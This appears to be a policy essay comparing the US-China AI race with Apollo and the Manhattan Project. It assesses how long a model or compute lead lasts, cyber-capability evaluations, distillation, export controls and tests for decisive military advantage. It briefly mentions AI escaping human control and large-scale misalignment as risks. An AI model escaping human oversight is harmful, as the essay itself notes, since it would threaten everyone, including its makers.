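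Nobody has since controlled the weather from orbit or put missiles on the Moon. The advisers' list has proved largely accurate, although they left out navigation and guessed that a Moon landing might cost "a couple of billion dollars", less than a tenth of the eventual price. Johnson was right that space would matter a great deal to armed forces, which now depend on satellites, but wrong that getting there first would bring control. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, sent the first probe to hit the Moon and put the first human in orbit, and none of this let it dictate to other countries. Americans landed on the Moon at about the time the Soviet Union overtook them in intercontinental missiles.

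Predictions that the leader in AI will rule the world often leave out how a country would use its new ability to control others, as Johnson's did. A good way to test them is the advisers' method of asking whether each proposed weapon is better than the one a country already has. It is harder to be as confident in the answers as the advisers were, because they could rely on laws of motion known since Newton, and nobody has a comparable theory of what AI will be able to do.

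### What the Moon landing secured

Kennedy chose the Moon because he thought the United States could get there first. Eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked Johnson for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, thought a Moon landing might be such a programme. The Soviet Union had begun working years earlier to put people into orbit, but Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, doubted that it had much of a head start on the Moon and thought that American industry might catch up by 1967. Johnson had warned three years earlier about control of the planet, but his reply to Kennedy, *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961), recommended the Moon partly for its propaganda value.

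The Apollo programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at roughly 4.4% in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. After five more landings, NASA told Congress that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no further money.

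People credit the space race with prestige, missiles, military satellites and a great deal of civilian science, but these came largely from separate programmes. The Moon landing secured the prestige but contributed nothing to the missiles. The United States was already developing the Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and Polaris missiles in 1957, and had begun work on spy satellites before Sputnik. Military rockets made spaceflight possible. The Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon had no use as a weapon, and the Pentagon cancelled both of its own projects for putting crews in orbit before either had carried anyone.

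Apollo did contribute to science, including by bringing back hundreds of kilograms of Moon rock. But instruments alone could do much of what scientists wanted from space, at far lower cost. The Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) reflected widespread doubt among leading scientists that sending people was worthwhile at all.

Prestige can improve a country's security. Eisenhower's advisers expected success in space to increase other countries' confidence in American military strength, and a government that looks strong may find it easier to keep allies and deter enemies. Still, this benefit is much smaller than the military advantage claimed in the race argument. Satellites are a better comparison than the Moon landing for the claim that a lead in AI will bring military power.

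The decades of scientific dominance that Rampell describes are also hard to credit to the moon landing. After Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed a White House science adviser and Congress funded science and mathematics teaching, though one of his cabinet members recalled that the education plan predated the satellite. If the alarm over Sputnik did some good, it did so through spending on schools and research, which is not evidence for removing restraints on companies.

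### How AI differs from Apollo

The AI race has no finish line, which weakens the argument that a country can win it outright but supports the more modest argument for staying ahead. The Soviet Union was no easier to attack after losing the race to the Moon, and the United States could stop going there once it had won. But if each new AI model adds a little to military strength, a country that falls behind is weaker for as long as it stays behind.

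The two efforts also differ in who funds them. Washington set Apollo's goal, paid for it, and more than tripled NASA's staff between 1960 and 1964, from roughly 10,000 to nearly 35,000 (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). In the Action Plan, the White House invokes the space race victory but proposes to win the AI race through "private-sector-led innovation" with less regulation. Apollo is a precedent for public money and a deadline, so it doesn't support that plan.

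AI companies are spending heavily without a national mission. American companies are expected to spend a trillion dollars or more on AI in 2027, over 20 times what Apollo cost in its most expensive year, after adjusting for inflation. This weakens the argument that the government must push them to move faster. It also means that a president could not end the AI build-out by cutting federal funding, as the government did with Apollo.

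AI is much easier to copy than space technology was. Western companies can download DeepSeek's models, and RUSI expected them to build on its techniques. The Soviet Union had no such way to get a Saturn V, and it never landed anyone on the Moon. Easy copying weakens the case for a sprint, although it strengthens the case for guarding secrets. Even in the space race, the Soviet lead in satellites lasted less than four months, because the United States could build satellites too. The American lead on the Moon is permanent only as a record of who landed first.

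AI has more uses than space technology, and this is the difference that most strengthens the race argument. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, thinks the space race largely affected telecommunications and aerospace. That leaves out weather forecasting and satellite navigation, but AI could still affect far more industries and far more of what an army does, so falling behind in using it could do a country more harm than falling behind in space.

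The United States also wants to sell its AI to foreign customers, whom it never needed for Apollo. Vivek Chilukuri, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), pointed out that the White House's talk of "dominance" is in tension with its hope that allies will build on American technology. Those allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

The comparison is weakest on safety. The first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. But no accident with a Moon rocket could have threatened the country that built it, so haste risked little beyond money and the lives of the crews. AI that escaped human control could threaten everyone, including its maker. The carelessness of Chinese laboratories is a reason for the United States to hurry only if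 hurrying makes a Chinese accident less likely.

### Cooperation during the race

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while they raced. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. That September he promised to propose a ban on weapons of mass destruction in space, in a speech to the United Nations quoted in Weather Modification History's *President Kennedy United Nations Address On Weather Modification*. In September 1963 he returned to the United Nations and suggested that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Soviet government did not take up the offer. Kennedy died two months later, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent.

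The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 achieved more. It forbids countries to claim the Moon, build military bases on it, or place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Space Review gives Johnson most of the credit. As president he needed to cut spending to pay for the Vietnam War, so he proposed a treaty that would remove the main prizes of the space race. The Space Review goes too far in crediting him with ending the race, since both countries were still trying to reach the Moon. But that makes the treaty a more interesting precedent, because before either had won the race, the rivals gave up military uses of space that Johnson had once feared.

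Bombs in orbit were fairly easy to give up, because Eisenhower's advisers had already explained why they were clumsy weapons and the treaty did not ban missiles or spy satellites. Governments would find it harder to give up military AI that they expected to be useful.

In July 1975 an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, and their crews visited each other. Engineers from the two countries had to share enough about their spacecraft to join them safely. The Moon race was over by then, so the mission fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China cooperation once an American victory is clear. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, signed during the race, is a better precedent for cooperating sooner.

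### The Manhattan Project as an alternative

Some officials compare AI with the Manhattan Project instead, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2025 the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, compared the same programme with Apollo, according to Firstpost's *Trump signs Genesis Mission order to drive AI-powered scientific breakthroughs*. The bomb supports the race argument better than Apollo does, because it was a weapon, it greatly changed what one country could do to another, and the United States was the only country to have it for four years.

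*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, explains why that comparison fails. Physicists understood nuclear fission before the project began in 1942, so most of the work was engineering: separating the right kind of uranium, making plutonium, and getting it to explode. The government could gather the leading experts and set them to work on one goal. When the first test bomb went off in July 1945, everyone there knew they had succeeded. AI researchers, by contrast, work for competing companies and have no agreed test for AGI.

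Some of their objections are weaker now. They doubted that anyone would spend as much on a single AI project as the United States spent on the bomb, about $30 billion in today's money, but AI companies have since spent far more. They also objected that nobody understands the principles of intelligence. This is still largely true, but scaling laws let companies improve their models without fully understanding them. A crash programme to build AGI would still lack a test for success, so the government would not know when to stop.

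The Manhattan Project is also a warning about racing. Its scientists feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme was nowhere near a working weapon. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. Physicists in Chicago had urged it not to and had predicted the arms race that followed.

Martin and Halina would rather compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison fits AI's spread through the economy much better than a comparison with the bomb does. It is less useful for judging the military claims, because countries did not fear that a rival's electrical grid would disarm them.

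## How large a lead is and how long it lasts

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and ended with a single Soviet test. A lead in AI is harder to date, because its length depends on what people measure. The United States is several months ahead in the quality of its models and has many times China's compute. The evidence is mixed on which country's AI more people use, and there is little public evidence about which is ahead in the AI that its armed forces have in service.

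### The lead in models

Researchers usually measure this lead as the time since American models reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. Dan Wang gave a range of six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026.

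*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a more recent comparison, gives a smaller number. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies sell access to but don't release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot made its model available for download on 4 November. This method adds a day to the gap every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so China looks closest just after a Chinese release. An average over several years, like Epoch AI's, depends less on the date.

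Raschka's figure is also only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies may have better models than the ones they offer for download, and Anthropic thinks they are starting to keep their best ones private. American companies have unreleased models too, which would make the true lead longer. Unreleased models could matter a great deal militarily, since a government could use one without the public seeing its score.

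The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, either deliberately or by accident, because the questions are widely available online. Private tests therefore deserve more weight. CAISI's estimate of eight months relies partly on two private tests.

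The lead also varies a lot between abilities. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models at front-end coding, building the parts of a website that users see. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* pointed out that one of those American models had come out only a week before Kimi K3.

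Government testers from Britain and the United States then tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, shows it behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It failed to use any of them to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so with about 20.

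The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation may explain the weak result. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, and a model can't learn from answers another model refused to give.

By September Zhipu had released a stronger hacking model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work with Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Mythos Preview, five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a wider set of hacking tests and found a gap of six to seven months. The lead in hacking is therefore probably about twice as long as Raschka's figure for general ability.

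By one well-known estimate, the US has hardly any lead. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one.

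Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the percentage gap between them without changing either model. A 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small preference, but the models could still be many months apart on harder tasks.

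### Compute, use and military systems

The American lead in compute is much larger, although estimates differ because they measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, which matches Wang's. 80,000 Hours put the ratio at roughly 16 to one, and Heffernan applies that figure to training compute.

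Anthropic cited a comparison of production plans in which the Chinese company Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China has far more computing power than those percentages suggest because its companies also use American chips. The production figures are most useful for judging what would happen if China lost access to those chips.

A large advantage in compute produces a fairly short lead in models. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If that relationship holds, the United States would have to double its advantage again, to 32-fold, to gain another three months.

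China does better in some measures of use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of companies' use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But OpenRouter attracts developers looking for cheap models, and its figures leave out everyone who goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. 80,000 Hours reported that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what those two do. ByteDance's chatbot has 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

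There seems to be no comparable figure for AI in military service. Anthropic says China's armed forces are buying commercial models, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that they are interested, but weak evidence about how many units have the software or how well it works in combat.

The best models are also too large for many weapons. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight powerful chips to run. The best open-weight model that fitted on one chip scored 40 on an index where the best open model scored about 63. A drone that has to work without a connection to a data centre can't use the best models, so a lead at the frontier may be a poor guide to the quality of the software on board.

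### What a few months are worth

METR, a research nonprofit, rates AI models by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the models complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are largely software work. If Chinese models follow the same path as American ones, a lead of m months means that the leading American model can complete tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long. For example, if the best American model completes 24-hour tasks half the time, a Chinese model 3.6 months behind would do the same for 12-hour tasks.

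| American lead | Ratio of task lengths | Longest task for the Chinese model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 13.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 6.2 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.4 hours |
| 24 months | 102 | 14 minutes |

The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would therefore be worth far more than today's, provided progress stays this fast. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a slower rate in September, with task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means tasks only 2.4 times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months, but METR's newer figure removes that difference.

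An army doesn't become four times as strong when its models can do tasks four times as long. METR measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, mostly in software work that nobody is trying to disrupt, and a weapon that worked half the time would often be useless. A lead may add very little for jobs that both countries' models can already do. It matters most while only one country's models can do something useful.

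Mythos Preview is the best recent example. In the five months before Fasano and colleagues reported on GLM-5.3, the organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They could start as soon as they had the model, so even a short lead was useful.

### How leads shrink

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own, R1, only four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. OpenAI had said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that releasing o1 revealed the most important fact, that the approach worked on a large scale. Competitors then knew where to focus their effort. OpenAI could have prevented this only by neither releasing the model nor announcing it.

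Arbel and Tokson also think o1 changed what the competition depended on. The American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money, but after o1 better algorithms mattered more, and Chinese researchers could find those themselves.

A developer can lose its entire lead by publishing its methods. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Open release also spreads methods in both directions between the US and China. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had made public, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

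The catch-up method that American companies complain about most is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. China's embassy called accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan. Arbel and Tokson mention that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. Distillation could explain this, but the model could also have learned it from the many ChatGPT conversations on the public internet.

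It is less clear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. In Heffernan's account of the Institute for Progress estimate, the American lead would be 13 months without distillation, which cuts it by about half, to the six and a half months that others have measured. ChinaTalk gives almost the same two figures but attributes the difference to all the advantages of following closely. Chinese companies can copy efficiency gains that American ones have already proved, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, and read researchers' blog posts. Blocking fraudulent accounts could nearly double the American lead if most of the difference comes from distillation, but it would achieve much less if the other advantages matter more.

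Few researchers seem to be taking their knowledge back to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research finding that, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Still, one well-informed recruit could greatly help a company that only needs to know which method works.

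Espionage could close a gap faster than anything else. Arbel and Tokson point out that private companies keep AI models in networked data centres, which are easier to break into than the classified facilities that hold nuclear secrets. A thief who copied a finished model would have all its abilities immediately, but would still need chips to run it and skilled people to build the next one.

### What preserves a lead

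Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Both technologies need expensive factories and know-how that people gain on the job and can't fully write down. An AI model is much easier to copy because it is a file. But companies train models on chips made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China can't buy or build. China also can't yet make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips.

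Export controls help the United States only as long as Chinese companies can't get American chips in other ways. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which is legal because the controls cover sales but not remote use. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington acts against chip rental and distillation.

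The United States also has more private investment in AI, at $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global (2026), while Heffernan gives $12.4 billion for China. The Chinese figure leaves out government funds, so the real difference in funding is smaller. Some of the American money pays for post-training, which turns a general text predictor into a model that can do specialised work. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. It requires specialised data and practice tasks, which Chinese laboratories still buy from outside suppliers, so expertise in post-training may be harder to copy than a model's basic design.

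### Could a lead become impossible to recover from?

Some people think that self-improving AI would end this pattern of leading and catching up, because a small lead would grow until the rival could never recover. The columnist Marc Thiessen quoted the defence executive Christian Brose making this argument in *The Washington Post* in September 2026. Anthropic makes a more cautious version of the argument when it claims that an advantage in chips compounds.

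Scaling laws support Arbel and Tokson's reply about diminishing returns, since each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Arbel and Tokson say that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth, but exponential growth alone would not be enough. It means that ability doubles at a steady rate, so a rival six months behind always trails by the same ratio. That ratio shrinks towards one if each doubling takes longer than the last, and keeps growing only if each takes less time. For a lead to be one that nobody could recover from, either the doublings must keep speeding up for long enough to produce a decisive weapon, or something must stop China from following the same path.

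Arbel and Tokson expect shortages to slow the leader. Electricity is their best example, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. However, Qian argues that China's extra electricity can't make up for a lack of advanced chips. A chip shortage would slow both countries, but it would slow China more. Shortages make a runaway lead less likely, but they don't necessarily make it easier for China to catch up.

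There is some evidence from 2026 that progress is accelerating. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous record. Scores had already been rising faster since companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and the new model's score was above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues connect the result to the debate about whether AI is speeding up AI research, but warn that it is a single data point. More compute could also explain the result, because the amount companies add each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year.

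Released models show no sign yet of a growing gap in months, which should appear if self-improvement were already pulling the United States further ahead. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. But if progress speeds up, even a steady gap in months means a growing gap in ability, and these figures do not measure any lead in models that American companies use only internally.

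### How quickly armed forces absorb AI

Anthropic expects governments to deploy new military abilities in "weeks, not years", whereas The Cipher Brief expects armed forces to take years. But slow adoption doesn't cancel a lead if both sides are equally slow. If each country needs three years to put a new model to military use, the one that gets the model six months earlier will still have the new ability six months earlier.

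The lead in military systems is roughly the lead in models plus the difference between the two countries' adoption times. If the United States has a six-month lead in models but needs 36 months to put one into service, while China needs 24, China would have the ability in service six months before the United States. Differences of this size are plausible when adoption takes years, and they could matter more than who built the model first. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated French and British forces that had at least as many tanks. The Germans had concentrated their tanks, fitted them with radios, and trained the crews to work with aircraft.

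The two estimates may also describe different stages of adoption. An army that wants AI to help choose targets has to connect its sensors, buy computers that work in the field, write rules for using the system and train people to follow them. That can easily take years, but replacing the model with a better one afterwards might take weeks. Anthropic's forecast is therefore most plausible for weapons that already run on such software. Even then, an army that installed every new model within weeks would have very little time to find out how each one fails.

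## What makes a military advantage distinct from existing technology

An army that gets a better model six months before its rival gains only what the model adds to the forces it already has. That gain is its added capability: what a force can do with AI minus what the same force could do without it, given the same money and time. If C is some measure of what the force can do, M the money and T the time, then

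added capability = C(with AI, M, T) − C(without AI, M, T).

AI's advantage should be measured against what the same money could otherwise have bought. If an intelligence agency spends $50 million on AI, its analysts might be able to check three times as many photographs a day as before. But if the same money would have hired enough people to check twice as many, AI has added only the number the agency used to check in a day. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) applies the same standard to AGI, which would bring a country power only if it did valuable tasks cost-effectively compared with the other options, and CNAS expects that it sometimes would not.

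A new capability gives a country a military advantage only if it gains more from it than its rival does. If the American and Chinese armed forces gain equally, a war between them may become more destructive without becoming easier for either to win.

### Five tests

Five questions help to separate a distinct military advantage from an expensive improvement:

1. Could existing forces do the same thing at a higher cost?
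2. Is the change one of speed and scale, or of kind?
3. Can the rival counter it cheaply?
4. Does the rival have it too?
5. Does it survive the rival's nuclear deterrent?

Four weapons of the last century show how the answers combine.

| Test | V-2 rocket | Stealth aircraft | Precision-guided weapons | Atomic bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing forces could do it at higher cost? | Bombers did it for less | Yes, with escorts and jamming aircraft | Sometimes, at enormous cost | Yes, with hundreds of bombers per city |
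| Speed and scale, or kind? | Kind | Mostly scale | Scale, but some impractical attacks became practical | Scale at first, later kind |
| Cheap counter? | None once launched | Partial and unreliable | Decoys, dispersal and jamming | None |
| Rival has it too? | No | Not for decades | Yes, within a few decades | Yes, after four years |
| Survives a nuclear deterrent? | No such deterrent existed | No | No | No such deterrent existed until 1949 |

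A weapon can be completely new and still add less than the old weapons that the same money would have bought. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and the Allies had nothing like it and could not shoot it down. But *No, AI will not win the next war*, an article in The Hill by two US Air Force majors, points out that Germany's V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets caused far fewer civilian casualties in Britain than ordinary bombing did. Each V-2 carried about a tonne of explosive and could be used only once. The comparison is a little unfair because few German bombers could reach London by 1944, but Germany could also have spent the money on fighters to defend its own cities.

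Precision-guided bombs only made bombing more accurate, but that gave a large military advantage. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and failed to bring it down, losing 11 aircraft. Two raids with guided bombs brought it down in 1972. Stealth also let a few aircraft carry out missions that had needed many. A Serbian crew shot down a stealth aircraft in 1999 with a missile system designed around 1960, but no other has been shot down in the same way, so this was not a dependable way to counter stealth.

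The United States could already destroy cities before it had the atomic bomb, which at first let it do so with fewer aircraft. In March 1945, about 300 bombers burned much of Tokyo in a night and killed at least 80,000 people. That August, one bomber killed a similar number at Hiroshima. The United States was still the only country with atomic bombs in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. But its monopoly didn't let it dictate to such a large rival, partly because it had only a few dozen bombs.

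### From a marginal improvement to a decisive advantage

Military advantages fall on a scale with four levels:

- **Improvement at the margin.** A force does its existing jobs somewhat better. Helicopters evacuated about 900,000 troops in Vietnam and saved many lives, but the United States still lost the war.
- **A lasting conventional edge.** A force wins more often or loses fewer people for years, as with stealth aircraft, but a capable enemy can still fight.
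- **Dominance below the nuclear level.** A country can defeat a rival's conventional forces or cripple its economy, but the rival keeps its nuclear deterrent.
- **Decisive military advantage.** Even a nuclear-armed rival can't resist or credibly threaten retaliation.

The upper two levels correspond to what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly". Its examples of weapons that could give a country subnuclear dominance are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys another country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. For a strategic monopoly, it suggests weapons that would expose or block a rival's nuclear forces, for instance by making the ocean transparent enough to find the rival's submarines.

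These descriptions cover what such weapons would achieve, but not whether anyone could build them. Subnuclear dominance also depends on the loser's restraint. A nuclear-armed government that had lost its power grid and army might threaten to use nuclear weapons, and the dominant country would have to be confident that the threat was a bluff. This level of advantage is therefore most useful against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes that a nuclear power would rather lose than escalate.

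In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, military capability must leap suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains with AI programmes of their own. Second, AI must undo nuclear deterrence. They allow that gradual gains might be enough if one country developed superintelligence unimpeded. They think unimpeded development is unlikely, since rivals who saw the advantage coming could sabotage or attack the project.

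Whether a leap counts as sudden depends on how far behind the rival is. If AI transforms a country's forces over a year, a rival three months behind has time to respond, but the change is too fast for one two years behind. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes gentle from abrupt improvement, and adds an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking. Spiky AI could bring a sudden leap in one kind of warfare while leaving the rest mostly unchanged.

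The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an even stricter standard, defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient for complete world domination. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough for that, since the United States was much more powerful than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to impose the governments it wanted. His other example, the island of North Sentinel in the Bay of Bengal, is weak because no modern state has tried to conquer it, although its few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently driven off outsiders. A Chinese lead in AI could be dangerous even if it didn't enable China to govern the United States, since it might be enough to win a war over Taiwan.

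### Revolutions in military affairs

Military analysts use the term "revolution in military affairs" for a change in kind, in which new ways of fighting and new organisation, often driven by technology, make earlier methods obsolete. *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) traces the idea to Soviet theorists who feared in the 1980s that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the idea and insisted that technology only makes a revolution possible.

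Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, divided such revolutions into four components and looked for each in American and Chinese military AI:

| Component | What it means | What Daniels found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technological change | The underlying technology improves | Rapid but uneven progress, with systems that often failed outside the conditions they trained in |
| Military systems evolution | Armed forces build the technology into equipment | Many projects, few of them mature |
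| Operational innovation | Commanders find new ways to fight with it | Very little |
| Organisational adaptation | Armed forces change their structure to suit | Neither country had reorganised because of AI |

He concluded that AI would probably bring evolutionary change over the next decade or so, mainly by improving the existing system of sensors and precision weapons. He wrote this in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his account of the technology is now badly out of date. His findings about how armies fight and organise themselves are less dated. Ukraine has since created a separate branch for unmanned systems, the sort of reorganisation he was looking for, although cheap drones prompted it more than AI did. Mandle (2026), of the US Army War College, doubts that even this is revolutionary. He regards the independence of Ukraine's early drone units as a temporary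 adaptation to how quickly drones arrived.

One of Daniels's historical examples is weaker than he suggests. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers before the Second World War, and he credits the American victory to better ideas about using them. But Japan massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, before the United States had fought that way. American shipyards also later built far more carriers than Japan could, so industry contributed to the victory as well as organisation.

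True military revolutions are rare. The analyst Andrew Krepinevich counts only ten since the 14th century, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, while Stephen Biddle lists six inventions whose effect on warfare people overestimated at the time, including dynamite, the machine gun and the atomic bomb. The bomb transformed deterrence, but armies went on fighting wars without it, and the US Army's experience helps to explain why it is on Biddle's list. In the 1950s the Army spent nearly a decade reorganising its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, which left it less ready for the missions it actually had, according to War on the Rocks.

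### From a better model to a military effect

CNAS describes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from the other changes

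Only one of these is directly military. Loss of control could leave the country that built AGI worse off. Economic growth could matter as much as any weapon, since a richer country can buy more of everything. But its effect is slow, and growth depends more on how widely a country uses AI than on when it built its best model.

The direct military route also has several steps, and adopting the model is only the first. A weakness at any step limits the whole effect, however good the model is. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an armed force unable to absorb AI is like someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. If an army adopts a model that plans supply routes better than staff officers do, it still needs enough lorries to carry out the plans. The largest gain comes only when a commander attempts an operation that the old supply system could not have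 supported and that the enemy hasn't prepared for.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) studies electricity and classes both it and AI as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses across industries, and become much more valuable as other technologies change to suit them. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which took decades. The first industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

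Armies and navies also found many uses for electricity. Searchlights revealed attackers at night, electric firing let a ship shoot all its guns at once, and the telegraph helped commanders coordinate mass armies. Hardly any of these would have decided a war alone, but their effects added up, and electrified factories let a country make more weapons. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw that it would let people on land give them orders at sea.

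Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces gain most from such a technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, Russia had excellent electric mines but little electrical industry, and it relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its armies had too little signalling equipment and too few people who could encrypt messages. The Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, which suggests that it did not struggle with electricity simply because it was poorer or worse organised. This is only one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and Russia's submarines also suffered because they depended on German engines.

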